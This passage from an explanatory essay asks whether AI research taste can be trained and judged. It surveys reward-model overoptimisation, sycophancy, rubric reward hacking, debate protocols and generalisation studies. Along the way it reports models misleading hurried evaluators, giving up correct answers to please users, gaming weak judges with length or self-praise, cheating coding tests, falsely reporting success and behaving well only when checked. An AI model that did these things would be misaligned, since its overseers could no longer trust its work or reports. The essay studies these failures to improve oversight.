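$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

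The first formula applies to picking the best answer and the second to reinforcement learning, each with its own constants. In both, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce it. In the first, the gold score peaks at *d* = $\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at the best of about 1,400 answers, and searching through more would make the chosen answer worse. Gao and colleagues derived the first formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

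The fall in the gold score shows that the reward model's errors were not simple independent noise. With normally distributed noise, the score would have kept rising, as quality does when *Q* and *B* are independent. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

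More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. Allowing more divergence than log *M* supports brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

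These experiments all concern the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. More comparisons don't close the second gap, between the judge and the truth. A reward model that copied the biased judge perfectly would still have *c* = 2.

### The experiment on convincing wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the second gap with real people. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards designed to resemble human judgments. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program.

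After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, but the work was hardly more often correct. Evaluators also missed more mistakes. With a reward trained for the story questions, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before training, and their acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. In their feedback, they described answers backed by invented or selectively chosen evidence, and programs that were harder to read.

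For a while this was the best evidence for premise 4. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story at all. The system therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how plausible an argument sounded.

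Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups using a newer model and full stories instead of shortened ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell slightly as the reward went up. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy rose only slightly. They did not repeat the human study or the other two set-ups.

In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team replied that they had withheld the story on purpose because hurried people can't check a long text either. The critics objected that the original paper hadn't mentioned this.

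The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary preference training makes models mislead people. But it is still a fair warning about what happens when neither the system nor the judge has the information needed to tell what is right. Someone judging a research proposal before anyone has run the experiments is in a similar position. The same kind of training made the model more accurate when the judge could check the argument against the story. So how much premise 4 matters probably depends more on what the judge can see than on whether the reward comes from approval.

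### Does approval create sycophancy?

Sycophancy means telling evaluators what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. People usually blame it on preference-based training. For example, suppose a user states a false belief, half of a model's possible answers agree with it, and the reward model scores an agreeing answer above a correcting one 60% of the time. If a developer samples two answers and keeps the one with the higher score, the kept answer will agree with the user 55% of the time. That is the 25% of cases where both answers agree, plus 60% of the 50% where only one does.

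Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general version for the best of *N* answers:

$$\text{change in agreement} = N \times \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(A,\;U^{N-1}\right).$$

*A* is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise, and *U* is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than that answer. Agreement therefore increases if agreeing answers make up a larger share of the top-scoring answers than of all answers, even if the typical agreeing answer scores badly.

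They then took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake, generated 64 answers agreeing with the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Selecting the best of *N* answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so the effect of selection depends on what the reward model has learned to favour.

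Much of a model's sycophancy may arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text (pretraining), then imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then trains on preferences. On three tests of sycophancy, models that had finished supervised fine-tuning already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

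This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, but human approval may still have contributed indirectly. If earlier chatbots wrote some of the example answers, the new model may have learned sycophancy from them. Somebody also chose those examples because they looked good.

The choice of test also matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models with only pretraining leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor. But they mostly kept their answer if the user only objected afterwards. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained ancestor, even after accounting for how firmly it had held them. When the objection named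 another option, most of these models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as doubtful ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a system weighing evidence would resist more when it was more certain.

That habit would be harmful in an AI research assistant. If a scientist said "I don't think that's right" about a sound objection to a favourite hypothesis, the assistant would often withdraw the objection. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that rewards favour sycophancy more when the person who asked a question also rates the answers. The scientists in Evans's study were in a similar position, because they rated ideas based on their own papers.

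### Gaming a scoring list

Developers often try to constrain an AI judge with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each task. The judge decides whether the work meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, then had three stronger AI models check the results.

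With a weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the score from three stronger models levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the judge had newly begun to count as met. In medicine, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. The weak judge would accept one of two required facts, or treat something as stated when the answer only hinted at it. With a stronger judge, the share didn't grow and stayed between 15% and 28%.

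But the stronger judge didn't solve the problem. In medicine, the three models preferred the trained system's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained system's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

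A rubric for research proposals would probably have the same gap. It can require a comparison with earlier methods and a section on limitations, but nobody can list all the ways a project might waste a year. The evidence is also limited because AI models made the overall judgments too, and they may share some blind spots.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately added bias to a judge, so the bias was known. One version of the judge gave a bonus to answers that contained self-praise. A small model trained with the unaltered judge improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on a test of medical answers. When trained with the self-praise bonus, it fell from 42.8 to 36.1. This is the case in the formula where persuasion lowers quality.

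In two of the eight combinations of task and bias, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. It tended to find biases sooner when good answers often had the rewarded feature anyway. This is a problem for research, where good work often comes with confident writing and ambitious plans.

### Are AI judges' faults different from people's?

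AI judges share several human weaknesses. According to Wen and colleagues, people tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and Wang and colleagues list flattery and length among the known biases of AI judges. AI judges probably pick up these biases because they learn from human writing and often from human ratings.

Other faults are new or much easier to produce. Sensitivity to the order of proposals, as in TASTE, is fairly harmless in a reward because a developer can average over both orders. A preference for AI writing, which several reward models showed in Xin and colleagues' tests, is worse because it always biases the reward in the same direction. A model that scores its own proposals also has the same blind spots as when it wrote them, and asking ten copies of it adds no new experience, whereas asking ten reviewers from different laboratories would.

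Using a model as the judge reduces some human faults. A model doesn't get tired after the fortieth proposal, and it can read a whole paper and its code when a person would have time only for the abstract. It has no career invested in a theory, although it may defer to a user who does. These advantages could easily outweigh the new biases when the model is judging finished work. They help less with an untried idea, because the evidence needed to judge it doesn't exist yet.

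### Why AI research errors might be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-generated research may go unnoticed more often than human errors, even if the system has no hidden goals. They give five reasons, some better supported than others.

Experiments bear most directly on optimisation pressure. Training removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Mahmoud and colleagues measured something very close to this with a weak AI judge, whose new approvals became less and less reliable. The evidence from humans is weaker now that the story experiment has turned out to depend on missing information.

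AI systems may also make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is secretly scheming but gives away the test by naming the file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. A real example may be GPT-6 Astra reporting its own output limit as a finding about other models, though people caught that mistake.

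Correlated AI outputs could make a large body of research less informative than it looks. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Models sometimes share tendencies, as in Trehan and Chopra's test of research directions. But nobody has established how strongly errors in whole research projects correlate, or whether human errors correlate less.

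The doubling of submissions to STOC shows that reviewers have more work, but it doesn't show how many more errors get through. The fifth reason is that solutions for very advanced AI may use arguments people can't follow. That is a prediction about future systems, and a proof checker can confirm the steps of any argument that researchers can state formally.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two measurements of misbehaviour by models from early 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models cut corners under pressure, but they don't measure how hard the results are to detect. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today.

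One reply to this argument is that people who know AI research contains hidden errors will trust each paper less, so a million AI papers might shift opinion only as much as a few thousand human ones. On this view, wasted work is a bigger problem than false confidence. That seems plausible for readers who know the error rate, but optimisation pressure could raise the rate without their noticing.

Another reader, who tests physical systems such as vehicles, replied that part of the problem is measurable. Engineers can list the situations that matter, check which ones their tests have covered, and keep searching for situations missing from the list. This wouldn't show whether the tests measure the right thing. A third reader thought Bowkis and colleagues had, if anything, been too optimistic about better ways of combining evidence. Before 2008, banks priced mortgage investments using correlations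 from a period when house prices had only risen. Their calculations could be correct given those correlations and still all fail at once when prices fell.

### Do exact checks do better?

Replacing a judge's approval with an automatic check removes the bias toward confident prose, but a system can also exploit the check. The 45% cheating rate came from coding tests, which are among the most exact rewards available. The damage may also extend beyond the rewarded task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat on coding rewards went on to misbehave in unrelated tasks.

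Verifiable rewards don't necessarily prevent sycophancy either. In Yang and colleagues' data, preference training raised one model's rate of agreeing with users' opinions from 79.6% to 81.8%, and the next stage, which used verifiable rewards, raised it to 93.5%. This may be a quirk of one training run, since the model's other two scores changed much less and the other model family trained with verifiable rewards showed no comparable jump. It is still a reason not to assume that rewards without human judgment leave sycophancy unchanged.

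The programming half of the disputed 2024 experiment falls between the two kinds of reward. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used an automatic check that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this check because hurried people test programs in much the same way. A system can therefore pick up the same bad habit from an incomplete check as from a hurried judge.

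Repairing a biased verifiable reward is different from repairing a biased preference reward. Shapira and colleagues describe the first bias as a failure of specification and the second as a reflection of the raters' own leanings. If a program passes by detecting the test, a developer can rewrite the test once and rerun it on every past attempt. If reviewers overrate ambitious plans, the developer first has to discover that they do, and the reviewers may not agree that it is a mistake. An exact check is therefore probably the safer reward where it covers most of what matters, as in choosing experiments for a fixed goal.

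### How to tell which part failed

A developer whose system scores better but does worse research needs to know whether the judge was fooled or the rubric was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues tested these separately. They first kept the rubric and used stronger judges. Where the score dropped, the original judge was at fault. They then kept the stronger judges and removed the rubric. Where the judges' preference reversed, the rubric had left something out.

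For research proposals, the stronger judge could be an expert with a week instead of half an hour. But even if the two judges agreed, both could be overrating the same untried ideas, as reviewers did in Si and colleagues' first study. So the developer would also have to carry out a random sample of proposals from before and after training. If careful experts approve of the later proposals but those projects turn out no better than the earlier ones, the cause is a mistaken belief that even good judges hold.

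With an automatic score, the developer can rerun the winning method to check whether it won by luck, then test it on a second measure that the system never saw. If the gain repeats in the rerun but doesn't appear on the second measure, that suggests the first measure was too narrow.

The hardest fault to detect is a system gradually learning what its reviewers miss. One test would be to plant known flaws in some proposals throughout training. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of the planted flaws at both the start and the end, but the share of the system's own flaws they catch falls from 70% to 40%. Because they still catch planted flaws at the same rate, the system's remaining errors must have become harder for them to see. Wen and colleagues could count undetected errors because they already had the right answers to their questions. In research, counting them would mean running enough of the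 projects to find out what the reviewers had missed.

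## Can judgment be trained without an equally capable judge?

According to premise 3, the reward for research taste has to come from people or models that already have the judgment it rewards. A developer might avoid this requirement in two ways. One is to give a weaker judge enough help to score work it could not assess alone, which AI researchers call scalable oversight. The other is to train a system on questions whose answers are easy to check, and hope that the judgment it learns carries over to research.

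### Smaller questions and written critiques

Decomposition splits a hard judgment into easier ones. The proposal discussed earlier would test a tutoring programme by comparing pupils who signed up with pupils who did not. A developer could ask a judge whether the two groups differ in anything besides the tutoring, and whether earlier studies have already answered the question, instead of asking whether the study is worth doing. If one of these questions is still too hard, the developer splits it again. Different people or models can answer the questions, and a fixed rule combines their answers into a score.

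An AI model can also critique a proposal by naming a flaw and pointing to the passage that contains it. The judge then has to confirm the flaw, which is usually much easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. However, AI critics sometimes invent flaws. Larger models are better critics, but they also write work that is harder to criticise, so a developer can't assume that critics will improve faster than writers.

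A critic rewarded for convincing the judge may learn to invent convincing flaws. Debate is meant to prevent this by letting the other side answer.

### What debate can do in theory

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which side is right. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

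In the earlier example, a company's plan to keep out a rival has to work against a million possible sequences of moves over six rounds. In a debate, one system defends the plan and the other attacks it. The attacker names the rival's most damaging first move, the defender names the company's answer, and they continue for six rounds. The judge then looks only at how that sequence ends. If the plan is sound, the defender has a good answer to every move, so the sequence ends well. If it isn't, a good enough attacker can find a sequence that ends badly.

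*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states the general result. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge's number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that includes many two-player games. With a single helper who can only supply a certificate, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

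Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how little the judge has to read. In a method called cross-examination, one debater (Alice) writes out every step of a computation, where each step combines two bits into one. The other debater (Bob) either accepts the result or points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's output for that step and its two inputs. For a computation with $s$ steps, this takes about

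$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A judge can therefore settle a dispute about a million-step computation by reading 23 bits, without being able to do the computation.

The result depends on three strong assumptions: Bob can find the wrong step, the judge can assess that step correctly, and the question has an exact definition. "Is this research problem important?" has no exact definition, and nobody can write out the steps that would settle it.

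Bob's task can be very hard even when the question is exact. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 independent steps, each of which looks 99% likely to be right. The chance that all 100 are right is about 37%, but Alice can defend any one of them convincingly, so Bob may know that the conclusion is false without being able to say where the argument fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

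*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives Bob an easier job than locating the flaw. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims, and Alice must then pick one probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low. The method is useful only if the problem is stable, which roughly means that the answer can't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The argument with 100 steps is unstable, since raising each step's probability from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that every step is right from 37% to 90%. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments, but Alice may be unable to establish true ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. It also has a stronger guarantee, under which a debater's best strategy does not depend on what the opponent does.

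### Do debates help real judges?

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but much less when everyone had the same information. This is discouraging for research proposals, because nobody has the results of an untried project. But debaters could still tell the judge about earlier work or point out a passage that the judge had misread.

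In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms with mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

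The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers. With about 100 people in each of the experiment's five parts, it is not clearly better than guessing. Groups did better when Carro and colleagues combined their answers by a weighted vote, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI models gained much less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. Letting judges talk did not reliably improve them, as with TASTE's paired discussions.

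Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. The stronger model wrote an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with seeing only the writer's defence. The score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In one of these three pairings, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the writer could solve 62.5%.

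Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, with the acceptance rate falling by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings. This is especially useful in training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the system for flawed work. A single critique was about as useful as a longer exchange.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that a weak judge needs a more knowledgeable critic and has to check the critic's objections. The judge can then be much less capable than the writer because the critic, a copy of the writer, supplies the missing ability. The critic will improve whenever the writer does, but it will also miss many of the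 errors the writer misses.

Training is a harder test, since both sides can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A smaller model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure progress, but not to set these rewards.

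| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the automatic check, and it made training more stable. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak, because the writer was learning to earn reward for wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. This matters because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, so it was helping to train a system better than itself.

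The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but it also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. A research proposal may need more than 150 words of criticism, and it has no correct answer that would reveal whether the critic had started to fool the judge.

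A wider gap between judge and producer makes oversight less reliable. In a 2025 study summarised by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and others rated players on a chess-style scale in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, and measured how often a weaker overseer succeeded against a stronger system. At the same rating gap, overseers did best in debate, but in all four games they succeeded less often as the system got stronger.

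### Where help for the judge runs out

Carlsmith doubts that these methods can make up for every lack of knowledge. He imagines a giant team trying to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. The team consists of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. He thinks they would struggle even if someone split up the work and AI systems debated the relevant points. Cross-examination reduces a long argument to one disputed step, but that doesn't help a judge who can't understand the step.

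Human string theorists might face the same problem with superhuman string theory. But training a system to match the best human experts is much less demanding, and Carlsmith thinks scalable oversight has a better chance of working in that case. His example also has a larger gap between judge and system than most developers would choose, since they can hire physicists.

Bowkis and colleagues object that splitting a fuzzy question can produce more fuzzy questions. For instance, to decide whether a powerful system is safe, experts might have to decide how much evidence an experiment on a different model provides about it, and they may disagree about this too. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

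They also point out that someone has to put the parts back together. In a deductive argument this is simple, because the conclusion follows if every step is true. Research evidence usually gives probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how the pieces of evidence are correlated. In the earlier example of ten papers on a system's safety, a judge could correctly give each paper a 20% chance of being wrong but badly misjudge the chance that all ten are wrong if it missed an assumption they share.

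This problem is worst when someone needs an absolute estimate, such as the chance that a system is safe to release. A ranking is often enough for a training reward. If two proposals depend on the same doubtful assumption, a mistake about it may affect both scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The mistake is more likely to change the order if the proposals depend on different assumptions, as proposals for different research directions usually do.

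Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system periodically condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results. A second system would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from these results alone, and its accuracy would be the first system's score. People would then have fewer results to check and fewer correlations to estimate.

### Taking the standard from published papers

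A weak judge can also do better with an answer key. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, made such keys from published papers. A language model read each paper and wrote down the goal the researchers started with and the features a good plan would need. Filtering left ten features per goal. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools. A good plan had to include a way to decide when to stop revising the instructions, which the goal didn't mention.

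Goel and colleagues then had Qwen3-30B, an open model, write a plan for each goal. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans using the list, which the model writing the plans didn't have access to. For each item, the grader also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items that passed, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words or had the wrong format.

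The judge started out as capable as the writer and did not change during training. The extra judgment came from the researchers who wrote the papers. They had learned what their projects needed partly by doing them. This approach avoids the need for an equally capable judge, at least for goals similar to ones people have already pursued.

To test the result, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, spending 225 hours in total. They preferred the later plans in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They also rated 84% of the listed items as necessary for a good plan. But they preferred the later plans on feasibility only 36% of the time, and found it somewhat less clear how to carry them out.

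The loss of feasibility seems to come from a weakness in the judge. During training, the efficiency scores given by the frozen copy rose, while those given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. From about step 120, the two models' overall scores diverged as well, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. A developer training the world's most capable model would have no stronger model to reveal this divergence, so it would have to ask experts during training as well as at the end.

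Nobody carried out the plans, and experts can overrate untested plans. Goel and colleagues also left people to decide which goals were new and worth pursuing, so the experiment supports training a system to plan a project, but not to choose one. A list taken from a paper may also undervalue a plan that reaches the same goal by a completely different method.

### Learning from easier questions

The other way to get around premise 3 relies on generalisation, where training on some tasks improves performance on others. In one form, weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker teacher and outperforms it. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on this problem.

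A student can outdo its only teacher. Suppose the teacher marks essays and gets 20% of the marks wrong at random. No simple rule reproduces those mistakes, so a student that looks for the simplest pattern in the marks may learn what makes an essay good. But if the teacher always gives confident essays higher marks, a simple rule does reproduce the mistake, and the student will probably learn it. Like averaging several judges, training on a teacher's marks removes random errors much better than systematic ones.

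Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on correct answers, but only to easier questions. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can mark the first two levels but not the third. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

Going from physics problems to research taste changes the kind of question as well as its difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues describe a smaller change of this kind, in which a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then has to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. Learning to predict the results might teach it what makes models behave honestly. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it will learn to predict their flawed results.

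There is good evidence that training in one field improves performance in others when the task stays the same. Goel and colleagues trained one model only on medical research goals, and AI graders then scored its machine learning plans 15% higher than the original model's. Models that learned to predict citations in computer science also got better at predicting them in other fields. Neither result shows that training a model in one kind of judgment improves another kind.

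### Do mathematics and code teach judgment?

Developers already train models heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. If this training also improved judgment on tasks that are harder to check, developers might not need a judge of research. Models' skill at writing may not be evidence of such an improvement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can train writing directly on human feedback, which is fairly reliable for that task.

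*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. The dataset contains short arguments on subjects such as ethics and AI safety, critiques of them, and expert ratings of how good each critique is. One argument is meant to derive a moral claim from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated this critique 0.9 out of 1, but three experts rated it between 0 and 0.05 because the premise only reports what someone believes.

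Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of similar models, in which one model reasoned at length before answering. The reasoning model judged critiques better in six pairs, worse in three, and equally well in one. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Their best guess was that models had learned this kind of reasoning mainly from mathematics and code, and that it did not carry over to conceptual questions.

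That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't settle it. The two best judges, GPT-5 and o3-pro, are reasoning models, but they were also newer and larger than most of the others, so their success doesn't show that transfer works either. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

A newer measure shows steady progress. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests that researchers at Redwood Research developed with Anthropic.

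| Test | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate critiques of arguments as experts do | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Give consistent answers to related questions | 20% |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 20% |

LMCA is a larger version of the 2025 dataset, with 1,461 critiques of 560 arguments. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. ACCoRD checks, for example, that a model doesn't rate "A and B" as more likely than "A" alone.

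In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

During those two years, developers greatly expanded training on mathematics and code, so the rise is consistent with transfer. But they also changed much else, including the text that models first learn from and the feedback they get on their arguments. The separate scores are a reason for caution, because models came closest to perfect on the test that has an answer key. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, while the best models remained well below the ceiling at rating arguments. Fable 5 also led Anthropic's models on many other tests but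 not on this index, so general ability doesn't fully determine how well a model judges arguments.

A better test of transfer would be to give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and code, then compare how well it and an unchanged copy judge arguments.

### How would anyone know that it worked?

Such a test still needs people to say which arguments are good. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as a basic problem with relying on generalisation, because people can't directly measure how well a skill has transferred to a task they can't evaluate. A developer could train on experts' judgments of research directions if those judgments could be trusted, but otherwise can't use them to confirm that training on something else worked.

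In practice, the problem is not entirely circular, because testing a model takes far fewer judgments than training it. By the same statistical standards as in the strategy example, about 180 comparisons with trusted answers can distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time. A developer could have several experts spend days on each comparison. This would reduce random errors and oversights, but it would not correct a false belief that all the experts share.

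Careful work seems to produce more trustworthy judgments, at least about arguments. For part of the 2025 dataset, four to six experts rated the same critiques independently, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, experts who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. However, one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques in the full dataset, so a model that scores well may partly have learned to agree with her.

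Bowkis and colleagues suggest two other sources of trusted answers. Researchers could use questions that are easy for experts but hard for everyone else, and see whether a method helps non-experts reach the experts' answers. They could also use research completed after a model's training cutoff, where people already know the outcome.

Carlsmith adds that evaluators can judge whatever produced a piece of work, which he calls process-focused evaluation, as well as the work itself, which he calls output-focused evaluation. For example, someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its arguments, or can look into its authors' reputation and other physicists' reviews. Most real evaluations combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent it. The same alibi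 would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence.

People reviewing a colleague's research usually have good reason to believe the colleague tried to do it well. They know less about an AI system's motives, so they may have to examine its work more closely. Process-focused evaluation could provide some of the missing knowledge. Researchers can study how a system behaves across many tasks they can check, or examine its internal activity for signs of deception. If they find that it consistently tries to give accurate answers, they have more reason to trust it on tasks they can't check. This doesn't work if the system behaves well only when it expects someone to check. These methods also provide better evidence of honest effort than of good taste, since an honest researcher can still choose bad problems.

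Carlsmith thinks automating experimental research would help with conceptual research, because studying these methods is mostly experimental work. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, decomposition and generalisation, and people could judge the methods by their results. For instance, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which forms of help let people find them.

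Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder in philosophy and in predicting the distant future, where researchers have few settled answers to test against. He suggests, among other things, building a simulation of a simple civilisation, having AI systems predict what will happen in it, and then running it to check the predictions. Researchers would learn which kinds of help improve predictions about the simulated world, but they would still have to judge whether the same help would work in the real one.
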